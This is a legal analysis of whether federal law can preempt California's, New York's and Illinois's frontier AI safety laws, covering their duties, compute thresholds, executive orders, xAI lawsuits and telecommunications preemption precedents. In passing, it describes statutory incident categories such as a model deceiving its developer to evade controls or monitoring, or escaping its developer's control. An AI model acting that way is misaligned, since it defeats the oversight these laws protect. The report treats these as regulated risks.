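# Which level of government may lawfully regulate frontier AI safety in the United States

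## The state laws on catastrophic AI risk and the rules that can override them

The federal government and the states can each pass laws on artificial intelligence, but under the Constitution a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. "Frontier AI" usually means the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Congress has passed no statute on the catastrophic risks of these models, but three states have: California with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), New York with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois with Senate Bill 315 (SB 315). This report calls them the state frontier laws. The White House has tried to override state AI rules by executive order, and members of Congress have drafted bills that would settle the matter by statute. Whether the state frontier laws can stand depends first on what they require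 and whom they apply to.

### What the three laws require

The first of these laws was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom approved on September 29, 2025, and which took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, then signed an amended version on March 27, 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Summaries of the New York law from before that date are unreliable. The amendment adopted California's revenue test for the largest developers and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, as Morrison Foerster noted in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The codified text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day. Governor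 JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

The text from the New York State Senate defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A frontier developer is a company that has trained such a model or begun to. If the company and its affiliates also had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and most of the duties apply to it. California uses the same computing and revenue thresholds. *Illinois joins growing state-level effort to regulate frontier AI*, from Latham & Watkins, gives the same revenue threshold for Illinois's audit duty.

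New York defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage, and the definition excludes risks from information that is already publicly available in similar form elsewhere. California's law uses the same thresholds. These statutes do not cover bias, privacy or copyright.

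A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document that explains how the company looks for and limits catastrophic risks. New York lists ten subjects for the framework, including the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that training produces and that make the model work), and the risks of using a model inside the company. Neither New York nor California sets how safe a model has to be. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wrote in its analysis of SB 53 that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards". But a company that departs from its own framework breaks the law. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study of how California is carrying out SB 53, describes the arrangement as a trade in which companies design the safety practices and disclose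 the evidence for them, and public bodies check the claims. A judge deciding whether such a law regulates disclosure or conduct will find elements of both.

Before releasing a new frontier model, every frontier developer must publish a short report on the model's intended uses, languages and restrictions. A large developer's report must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. In New York, a large developer must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, normally every three months.

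New York requires developers to report four kinds of safety incident: theft of or tampering with model weights that results in death or injury; a catastrophic risk that materializes and causes harm; loss of control of a model that results in death or injury; and, even if no one is harmed, a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Developers must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has happened or learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. California allows 15 days, according to the September analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). Illinois allows 72 hours, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

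The states differ on whistleblower protection. SB 53 added a chapter to California's Labor Code that protects employees who work on these risks and report a serious danger to the authorities. Illinois also protects employees, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. New York's legislature left both whistleblower protection and outside audits out of the final act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Employees in New York must rely on the state's general whistleblower statute.

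| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
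| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Sources | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | New York State Senate | Illinois Senate GOP; Latham & Watkins |

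Illinois's main addition is an annual audit. California's bill included a similar requirement, starting in 2030, but legislators dropped it to meet objections. In Illinois, an outside firm with no financial interest in the developer will check each year whether the company has complied with its framework, and the company must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, according to a summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft. Law firms disagree about which duties besides the audit are delayed until 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists the framework duty, while McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* lists transparency reporting. A developer planning for January 2027 would do better to work from the enrolled act than from either summary.

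New York adds a requirement of its own that gets less attention. From 2027, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement (owners, offices, contact people) and paying its share of the cost of running the program. Missing the filing can cost $1,000 a day. The requirement resembles a license, but the provision gives the office no power to reject a company because its model is unsafe.

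California may soon go much further. In September 2026 Newsom signed two bills that set rules for AI auditors and for organizations that verify AI systems. In November the state published recommendations for mandatory baseline standards, continuing third-party oversight, and powers to order the emergency shutdown of a model and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. These recommendations, announced in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), are not law. They would raise harder constitutional questions than anything now in force, since a shutdown order controls the product itself.

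### Powerful models below the computing line

Legislators chose a computing threshold because operations are fairly easy to count and more of them had generally meant a more capable model. That link has weakened. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that some of these models set new performance records.

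Such models may still fall under the state laws, depending on which training operations count. Developers first train a model on a vast body of text and then refine it, increasingly by reinforcement learning, in which the model practices tasks and training rewards its successes. Counting only the first stage could understate the total. California's law counts the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), and New York's text uses nearly the same words. A model with 7 × 10^25 operations in its first stage and 4 × 10^25 in later ones is therefore a frontier model, because the total of 1.1 × 10^26 exceeds the threshold even though neither figure does alone. Illinois very probably counts the same way, since its legislature modeled SB 315 on the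 other two laws and Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three "substantially harmonized".

Anthropic's figure appears to pass this check. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification on social media that the figure includes the later stages of training. That is second-hand, and a regulator would want it in writing. If the clarification is correct, most of the year's Claude models are not frontier models under the legal definition.

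Anthropic is probably still a large frontier developer. One model above the line is enough, and Vladimir Nesov, another commenter in backslashN's thread, points out that "most" allows for the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to exceed it. But the main duties apply model by model. In New York, a developer must publish the release report for a new frontier model and must report an incident when it involves a frontier model. A Claude model below the line could go on sale there in 2027 without a release report, and if it deceived its developer to escape monitoring, the 72-hour reporting deadline would not apply. Anthropic publishes safety documents for its models anyway, but those for models below the line could not be enforced under the frontier laws. A generally applicable law (one that does not single out AI, such as ordinary consumer protection law) could still cover a false statement.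 A company that kept every model under the line would have no duties under these acts, regardless of its earnings.

The definition's wording is also open to argument in some cases. It adds later work to the original run, so a developer that keeps extending one base model through several releases accumulates operations, and a release that used little computing on its own may exceed the threshold. New York's original 2025 text covered some models made by distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The amended definition does not mention them, so the computing that went into the stronger model would seem not to count toward the distilled model's total.

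In *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, the Reason Foundation approved of the law's limited reach but warned that a fixed compute threshold would come to miss models "just as powerful but trained with less compute". It assumed that efficiency doubles about every 16 months. Anthropic's disclosure came a little over 14 months after Newsom signed SB 53. An earlier draft let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covers, but legislators removed that power, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The California Department of Technology must review the definition by January 1, 2027, and annually after that, but it can only recommend changes, so moving the threshold will take another statute.

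### Where the developers are

Frontier AI companies are concentrated in California. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, Google in Mountain View and Meta in Menlo Park, all within about an hour of one another. Newsom claimed in California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) that 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are in the state, though that count includes many firms that train nothing near the frontier and omits Google and Meta, which are publicly traded. Microsoft and Amazon, however, have their headquarters in Washington State. SpaceX, which now owns the Grok developer xAI, has its headquarters in Texas, although xAI built up its research staff in Palo Alto.

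Most of the computers are in other states. The world's largest AI data center is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to *Our latest work* by the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI has used a very large site in Abilene, Texas, and Amazon built one in Indiana for Anthropic. Companies choose sites based on land and electricity, and a company's engineers can run a data center from a thousand miles away.

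A single model can be trained in Indiana, subject to safety decisions made in San Francisco, and used everywhere. Here, a developer's home state means the state where it has its headquarters and makes its main safety decisions, which for most of these companies is California. New York's RAISE Act covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, so it applies to a San Francisco company with customers in Manhattan even if the company wrote none of the model's code in New York.

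### When federal law displaces state law

The Constitution empowers Congress to regulate commerce among the states, and the Supreme Court reads that power broadly. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Court held that Congress could forbid patients to grow marijuana at home for their own medical use because such growing, taken together, affects a national market. A company that trains a model in one state and sells access to it in all fifty is much more clearly engaged in interstate commerce, so a challenge to Congress's power to set safety rules for frontier developers would almost certainly fail. The current dispute is over what the states may do while Congress has not acted.

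Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause. In *Puerto Rico Department of Consumer Affairs v. Isla Petroleum* (1988), the Supreme Court rejected oil companies' argument that Congress, by ending its own price controls, had meant to leave the market free of state controls too. The Court held that a preference for free markets does not preempt state law unless a federal enactment still in force expresses it. Congress also cannot order state legislatures not to legislate. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), a sports betting case, the Court held that a federal provision preempts state law only if it regulates private parties, by imposing duties on them or giving them rights.

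Express preemption is preemption stated in the text of a federal statute. The federal cigarette labeling law, for example, bars states from imposing requirements "based on smoking and health" on the advertising of properly labeled cigarettes. In *Lorillard Tobacco v. Reilly* (2001), the Supreme Court held that this clause displaced a Massachusetts rule restricting cigarette advertisements near schools. Many statutes pair such a clause with a savings clause, which keeps named kinds of state law in force, and much litigation is about the boundary between the two.

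Under field preemption, courts infer that federal law displaces state law because Congress has taken over a whole subject. Arizona made it a state crime for a foreign national to fail to carry federal registration papers, which federal law already punished. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court struck the provision down because Congress had occupied the field of alien registration. The Court rejected Arizona's argument that it was only backing up the federal rule, because even a matching state law is preempted in an occupied field.

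Conflict preemption arises when obeying both state and federal law is impossible, or when the state law obstructs a federal purpose. The standard example of impossibility comes from *Florida Lime & Avocado Growers v. Paul* (1963), in which the Court imagined a federal rule against marketing avocados with more than 7 percent oil and a state rule against selling any with less than 8. (The real rules in that case were compatible, and California's survived the preemption challenge.) Obstruction is a looser test that gives judges more discretion. Massachusetts once restricted state purchases from companies that did business in Burma. Congress then gave the president flexible authority over sanctions on that country, and in *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000) the Court held that the state law obstructed the federal sanctions policy, even though a company could comply with both.

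A claim that companies cannot comply with both federal law and the current state frontier laws is unlikely to succeed, because the challenger would need a federal rule that forbids something a state requires, such as publishing a safety framework. To handle overlap, New York's law lets the New York office designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state's. A developer can then satisfy the state deadline by meeting the federal one and sending the state a copy of the report.

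When the reach of a federal law is unclear, courts start from a presumption against preemption. In *Rice v. Santa Fe Elevator* (1947), the Supreme Court said it would assume that Congress had not meant to override the states' historic police powers, their general authority over health, safety and welfare, unless that was Congress's "clear and manifest purpose". Two later decisions weakened the presumption. In *United States v. Locke* (2000), the Court refused to apply it to Washington State's regulation of oil tankers, a subject with a long history of federal control. In *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016), it said that judges should read express preemption clauses without any presumption. Federal appeals courts have since divided over whether the 2016 rule also applies to state health and safety laws.

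Both sides can draw on the definition of catastrophic risk. Preventing mass death and a billion dollars in property damage is among the most traditional concerns of state government. Biological weapons and cyberattacks sound like national defense, and a challenger will compare state rules about them to Washington State's tanker rules in *Locke*. The states have the stronger argument for now, because *Locke* relied on two centuries of federal shipping legislation and nothing comparable exists for companies that train AI models. Each new federal program makes the comparison slightly more plausible.

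Even without a federal statute to rely on, a challenger can invoke the dormant Commerce Clause, a limit on state laws that courts infer from Congress's power over interstate commerce. Courts use it mainly against laws that favor in-state businesses over out-of-state ones, and occasionally against an even-handed law whose burden on interstate trade far outweighs its local benefits.

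## Is there a federal law that displaces the state law?

Every preemption argument compares a state law with a federal one, so a judge must first identify the federal law. The Supremacy Clause gives priority to the Constitution, federal laws and treaties. An agency's rule or order also has priority if a statute authorizes it. A president's stated goals do not, except under a narrow and disputed exception for foreign affairs. A challenger who cannot identify a statute, or a binding action authorized by one, will usually have to argue that the state law violates the Constitution itself, perhaps by burdening interstate commerce or compelling speech.

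The Supreme Court insisted on this starting point in *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020). Three men without permission to work in the United States had used other people's Social Security numbers on tax forms for new employers, and Kansas prosecuted them under its ordinary fraud and identity-theft laws. They argued that federal law already governed the hiring of unauthorized workers, and that state prosecutions interfered with federal officials' choices about whom to charge. The Court ruled 5–4 for Kansas. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that the Supremacy Clause protects federal laws, "not the criminal law enforcement priorities or preferences of federal officers". He added that the federal right or restriction a challenger relies on "must stem from either the Constitution itself or a valid statute enacted by Congress". Even the four justices who would have blocked the prosecutions relied on a statute,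 the Immigration Reform and Control Act of 1986.

Under *Garcia*, discretion that Congress has written into law, such as the president's power over the Burma sanctions in *Crosby*, can still displace state law. Whether a federal action on AI does so therefore depends a good deal on whether it comes from a statute and whether it binds anyone outside the government.

### The federal actions and their legal force

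President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on December 11, 2025. The order's stated policy is American dominance in AI through a "minimally burdensome" national framework. Trump wrote that the administration "must act with the Congress" to create that framework, and presented the order's measures as steps to take "until such a national standard exists". A state's lawyer would quote both phrases as Trump's admission that there is not yet a national standard that might displace state law.

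An executive order can override state law when it carries out a power that the president holds under a statute or the Constitution. In *Letter Carriers v. Austin* (1974), the Supreme Court relied on an order about labor relations in the federal workforce to throw out state libel judgments against a postal union. Unlike that order, which gave unions and workers rights, Order 14365 gives developers none. It instructs federal officials, and under its last section it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. It therefore regulates no private party and fails the test from *Murphy v. NCAA*.

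The order created an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the president's policy. Trump listed possible grounds: that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is otherwise unlawful. The Task Force provides lawyers and money to pursue these arguments but doesn't change the law. If it sues California over SB 53 and argues that a federal regulation preempts it, it will have to identify that regulation, as any private company would.

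Trump also told the Commerce Department to publish a review of "onerous" state AI laws within 90 days, by March 11, 2026. The review had to identify, among others, laws that may force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. These could include the state frontier laws, which consist largely of disclosure duties. Commerce had not yet published the review when the law firm Jenner & Block summarized the position for clients that spring. A finding that a state law is onerous would be a policy opinion, and no court would have to defer to it.

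The review's practical force comes from money. A state with a law on the list is to lose part of its remaining federal broadband funding, as far as federal law allows. Agencies must also consider making other grants conditional on a binding agreement not to enforce the law while the grant runs. Only the state attorney general can bring enforcement cases under the frontier laws, so a single agreement of this kind could suspend a state's act without any court finding it preempted. Whether an agency may attach such a condition depends on the statute behind each grant, and whether a governor or attorney general may accept it depends on state law. (The order also asked two independent agencies, the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission, to look for preemptive powers of their own.)

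In June 2026 Trump signed another order, calling for a "voluntary framework" that gives the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). The order disclaims any licensing requirement. A company can refuse access without breaking the law, and one that grants it can still publish the report that California requires on release day. A challenger could argue that state disclosure duties make companies less willing to cooperate with federal testers, but there is no federal statute for those duties to obstruct. It would also be hard for a judge to find that California has frustrated the framework's terms, because nobody outside the program has seen them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026)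 reports that the government was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November.

One federal action did bind a developer. Lawfare reported that the Commerce Department used export controls on June 12 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on July 1. Commerce's export powers come from a statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and a valid order under it overrides any state law that requires the opposite.

 

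The only preemption clause in that legislation concerns state laws on foreign boycotts, so it can displace other state laws only through an actual conflict. During the 19 days of the withdrawal, a state rule requiring Anthropic to keep offering the models would have been preempted, but no state had such a rule. SB 53, the only frontier law then in force, specifies what developers must publish when they release a model but does not require them to release one.

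Lawfare's analysis calls the combined result a licensing system in practice. Companies may experience it that way, but courts infer field preemption from what Congress has enacted. Occasional use of export powers, alongside an order that disclaims licensing, is weak evidence that Congress has taken over the regulation of AI model safety.

### A conflict that would displace a state duty

Suppose a state requires developers to publish the complete results of every catastrophic-risk test before releasing a model, with no exceptions. A developer finds that its new model can take control of a widely used type of industrial equipment. The Commerce Department uses its export powers to order the developer not to disclose those results to any foreign national. Foreign nationals can read a public website, so posting the results would breach the federal order, and withholding them would breach the state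 law.

In *Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett* (2013), a case about a generic drug, the Supreme Court held that a manufacturer need not stop selling its product to escape a conflict between federal and state law. The state therefore cannot defend its publication duty by arguing that the company could obey both the order and the state law by not releasing the model. The duty is displaced only for these results and only while the order is in force. The company must still publish its other results and meet its other duties under the state law.

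The outcome could depend on timing, because export regulations generally do not cover information that is already public. A company that posted the results before an order arrived might have nothing left to withhold. The order must also fall within the powers Congress gave Commerce. A state would find it hard to challenge an order on that ground, because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the usual judicial review of agency action.

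California's actual law, SB 53, avoids most of the problem. It requires only summaries of risk assessments, and it lets a developer redact its published documents to comply with federal law or protect national security. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit. A company under the imagined order could therefore obey both governments by redacting its report and explaining the redactions.

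Confidential reports to state officials are more likely to conflict with federal law. New York requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of internal use. If a federal order barred a developer from disclosing certain findings outside the federal government, the developer could not lawfully include them in its summaries, and the order would override New York's requirement for those findings.

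An informal federal request does not displace state law. Lawfare reports that OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 because the government asked it to. If a federal official merely asks a company to delay an incident report, the company must still file it by the state deadline.

### The argument from national security and foreign affairs

A challenger who cannot show a direct conflict between state and federal law can still argue more broadly that catastrophic AI risk is a matter of national defense and diplomacy, where the country needs one policy. The state frontier laws cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and the theft of model weights, which a foreign intelligence service might well attempt. The federal government has already treated two models as an export control issue. Four Supreme Court cases give this argument some support.

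In *Hines v. Davidowitz* (1941), the Court blocked a Pennsylvania law that made foreign nationals register every year and carry an identity card. Congress had passed its own registration law without a card requirement. The justices reasoned that mistreatment of foreign nationals can start international disputes, and they read the federal law as a single national system that states could not supplement. *Crosby* extended this reasoning to the president's bargaining power. Massachusetts had imposed its own penalties on companies that dealt with Burma, which left the president with less to offer or threaten. A challenger would argue that fifty sets of state AI rules similarly weaken a president's position in negotiations with China over model security.

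*American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) is closer on its facts because it involved a California disclosure law, which the Court struck down. The law required insurers to disclose details of policies that they or their affiliates had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, so that Holocaust survivors and their heirs could pursue claims. President Bill Clinton's administration had agreed with Germany to handle such claims through a compensation fund and a voluntary international commission. Although the agreement contained no preemption clause, the Court held by five votes to four that California's approach interfered with the president's. An AI developer could argue that California is likewise interfering with a federal preference for voluntary cooperation by requiring publication under threat of penalties.

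The most expansive precedent is *Zschernig v. Miller* (1968). Oregon limited inheritance by people in countries that might confiscate the property, and its judges had used the law to pass judgment on communist governments. The Supreme Court struck it down for intruding on foreign affairs, without relying on any conflicting statute or treaty. The Court has not struck down another state law on that ground alone, but lower courts still apply the reasoning. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, relied on it in *Movsesian v. Victoria Versicherung* (2012) to invalidate a California law on insurance claims arising from the Armenian genocide.

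The states' first reply is that most of these rulings rested on a federal statute or an international agreement. *Hines* rested on a registration statute and *Crosby* on a sanctions statute, and in *Crosby* the Court declined to decide whether the foreign-affairs power alone would have been enough. *Garamendi* rested on signed agreements with foreign governments, made under a long-accepted presidential practice of settling claims. The Court stressed that limit in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), after President George W. Bush directed state courts to comply with a judgment of the International Court of Justice about Mexican nationals on death row. The justices held that the president could not turn the judgment into binding domestic law on his own, and they confined the claims-settlement cases to "a narrow set of circumstances".

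*Barclays Bank v. Franchise Tax Board* (1994) helps the states even more. California taxed multinational companies by a method that foreign governments disliked and federal officials had criticized. The Court upheld the tax and gave no preemptive effect to "Executive Branch communications that express federal policy but lack the force of law". Congress had considered restricting the method but had not done so, which strengthened California's case. Order 14365 looks much more like those communications than like the agreement with Germany, because it expresses a preference about domestic regulation and calls for legislation.

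The frontier laws also differ from the state laws that courts struck down. Massachusetts's law singled out Burma, and California's insurance laws concerned historical wrongs abroad. SB 53 treats San Francisco and foreign developers alike and aims to prevent deaths and property damage, a traditional state concern. In *United States v. California* (2020), a federal district judge rejected the first Trump administration's foreign-affairs challenge to California's agreement with Quebec to link their carbon markets, even though that program directly involved a foreign government.

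Under current law, the states should defeat a general challenge of this kind. A narrower claim, such as one about publishing the details of a particular foreign theft, would have a better chance, as would a claim based on a new international agreement. If the United States agreed with another government to keep certain model-security information confidential, a state law requiring its publication would be seriously vulnerable under *Garamendi*.

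### What xAI has argued in court

Elon Musk's company xAI has sued three states over AI laws. None of the laws concerns catastrophic risk, but the suits show which legal theories a well-funded company and the Justice Department chose as their best.

The first suit challenged a California statute, AB 2013, which requires developers of publicly available generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. xAI sued Attorney General Rob Bonta in late 2025 under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. It argued that the state was compelling speech and taking trade secrets. Judge Jesus Bernal refused a preliminary injunction in early March 2026. He accepted that xAI had standing to sue but found the takings claim too abstract, according to the trade publication PPC Land. xAI had to show that its datasets were trade secrets but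 had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

Bernal ruled against xAI but saw "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). An injunction requires a likelihood of success. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, and California asked that court in July to affirm. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief the institute filed the same month in favor of transparency. Of the three suits, this one matters most to SB 53 because a broad ruling on compelled disclosure would also apply to the requirement to publish safety frameworks, whether or not any federal law preempts it.

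Colorado's law instead required developers to take reasonable care against "algorithmic discrimination" by AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending. The introduction to xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed on April 9 against Attorney General Philip Weiser, sets out claims under the First Amendment, the dormant Commerce Clause and the Equal Protection Clause, and argues that the law is too vague. It does not argue that federal law preempts Colorado's. xAI does accuse Colorado of overriding "the national economic and security imperative of American AI dominance", but it presents this as a harm and does not tie it to a federal statute.

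The Justice Department moved to join the case on April 24, its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department was well placed to identify a federal law that displaced Colorado's, but it instead alleged that the state violated equal protection by pushing companies to discriminate by race and sex.

The court never had to choose between these theories. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* reports that xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado jointly asked for a pause because the legislature might change the law, and that a magistrate judge shielded companies from penalties in the meantime. Colorado had repealed the law by July, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026). The repeal was a political success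 for opponents of state AI laws, but the case set no precedent.

Judge Donovan Frank has refused three times to block a Minnesota law that makes website and software operators liable if users can create realistic nude images of identifiable people from ordinary photographs. xAI sued Attorney General Keith Ellison on July 27, 2026, five days before the law took effect, arguing that it violated the First Amendment. In the first ruling, *Order* (2026), Frank pointed to the company's delay of nearly three months. In September he again relied on the lack of irreparable harm and left the First Amendment question open, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026). Within days he also refused to suspend the law during xAI's appeal, for the same reasons, as Miller reported in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI 'nudify' law during appeal* (2026).

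Federal law came up in the arguments, but not as a ground for preemption. xAI cited the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent, as evidence that Minnesota could have protected victims while restricting less speech. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) replies that such laws act only after someone has made the image. On the merits, the brief answers only First Amendment arguments. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Justice Department filed a statement that took no side on the injunction but argued that Minnesota's law reached further than federal law. A state law that goes further than a federal one is preempted only if Congress meant the federal law to be the limit.

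On October 2 the Eighth Circuit put Minnesota's law on hold during the appeal, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) noted that the order was one sentence long and gave no reasons. The order is a victory for xAI, but without reasons it can't be cited to support a theory of preemption.

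No ruling in the three suits has been based on preemption, but a separate case came closer. Musk's social media company X challenged a Minnesota law on election deepfakes under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields online platforms from many claims over what their users post and expressly overrides inconsistent state laws. Judge Laura Provinzino dismissed that claim, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. TechStory's coverage suggests she did so because X had not shown a concrete injury, so the ruling does little to clarify how far Section 230 reaches. The statute would be poorly suited to challenging the frontier laws anyway, because they regulate a developer's own testing and reporting.

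### No reported challenge to the frontier laws

No lawsuit against SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315 was publicly known by early December 2026. xAI sued California over AB 2013, its training data law, but not over SB 53, which took effect the same day. Developers may have little reason to challenge SB 53. They already publish much of what it requires, and Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. A fine of up to $1 million is also small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

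A challenger who wants to block the New York and Illinois laws before they take effect on January 1, 2027, has little time left. Frank counted a delay of less than three months against xAI. New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act more than eight months ago, and Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July. Other courts may be more lenient, and the Eighth Circuit granted xAI its injunction despite the delay. A company could also wait for an enforcement action and raise preemption as a defense, but it would still need a federal law to base that defense on.

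## Can a federal agency override the state? The telecommunications cases

A valid federal agency regulation could preempt state law. Two agencies have taken an interest in state AI laws: the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone, radio and cable companies, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive business practices. Each can preempt state law only as far as Congress has authorized, and courts have defined much of that limit in disputes between the FCC and the states.

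### Who regulates a telephone switch

The Communications Act of 1934 gives the FCC authority over interstate and foreign communication by wire and radio. Section 2(b) denies it jurisdiction over the charges, practices and facilities of intrastate service, which Congress left to state commissions. The division is awkward because the same wires and switches carry both intrastate and interstate calls.

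*Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986) concerned depreciation, the yearly share of a piece of equipment's cost that a telephone company may recover from customers. The FCC wanted companies to write off equipment faster, to encourage modernization and competition, and it ordered states to use its methods when they set local rates. A company can follow different federal and state methods by keeping two sets of books. For example, a company might buy a $1 million switch and use it 30 percent of the time for interstate calls. The FCC, assuming a ten-year life, would let the company recover $30,000 a year through interstate rates, while a state assuming twenty years would allow $35,000 a year through local rates for the other 70 percent.

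The Supreme Court ruled for the states, 5–2. The FCC had argued that slow depreciation under state rules would frustrate federal policy. Justice William Brennan replied that an agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress gives it power, even if it has a good policy reason. The Court left room for the FCC to override states when the interstate and intrastate parts of a subject cannot be separated. Lower courts had already let the FCC override state limits on which telephones customers could plug in, since a household uses the same phone for interstate and intrastate calls.

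AI services would easily fit that exception, because a developer cannot train one model for calls within California and another for the rest of the country. But the exception only extends an agency's existing power over the interstate part of a service to the intrastate part, so an agency with no authority over AI models could not use it.

### Net neutrality

The dispute over net neutrality tested whether a federal agency that chooses not to regulate an industry can also stop the states from regulating it. Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should not block or slow lawful websites, or charge them for faster delivery. Under the Communications Act, the FCC can impose such duties on a "telecommunications service", which it may regulate much like telephone service, but it has far less power over an "information service". In 2015, the FCC classified broadband as a telecommunications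 service and adopted net neutrality rules. Under new leadership, it reclassified broadband as an information service in an order released in January 2018, repealed most of the rules, and forbade the states to adopt rules like the ones it had repealed.

In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld most of the repeal but voted two to one to strike down the ban on state rules. By reclassifying broadband, the FCC had given up the power it would have needed to impose such a ban. The majority wrote that where the agency "lacks the authority to regulate, it equally lacks the power to preempt state law". The majority left open whether a particular state law might conflict with the 2018 order.

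California enacted its own net neutrality law in 2018, and internet providers argued that it conflicted with the FCC's decision to regulate them lightly. In *ACA Connects v. Bonta* (2022), the Ninth Circuit disagreed and affirmed a refusal to block the law. It also rejected the argument that the Communications Act bars states from regulating any interstate communications. Because the case was at the preliminary injunction stage, the court decided only that the providers were unlikely to win, but its reasoning left them little to argue at trial.

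New York went further and regulated prices, with a 2021 law that requires providers to offer low-income households broadband for no more than $15 a month, or $20 for a faster service. A district judge blocked the law, but a divided Second Circuit reversed in *New York State Telecommunications Association v. James* (*NYSTA v. James*, 2024). The court held that the Act does not reserve the pricing of interstate services to the federal government, and that the FCC could not preempt state rate rules when it had no power to impose such rules itself. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in December 2024.

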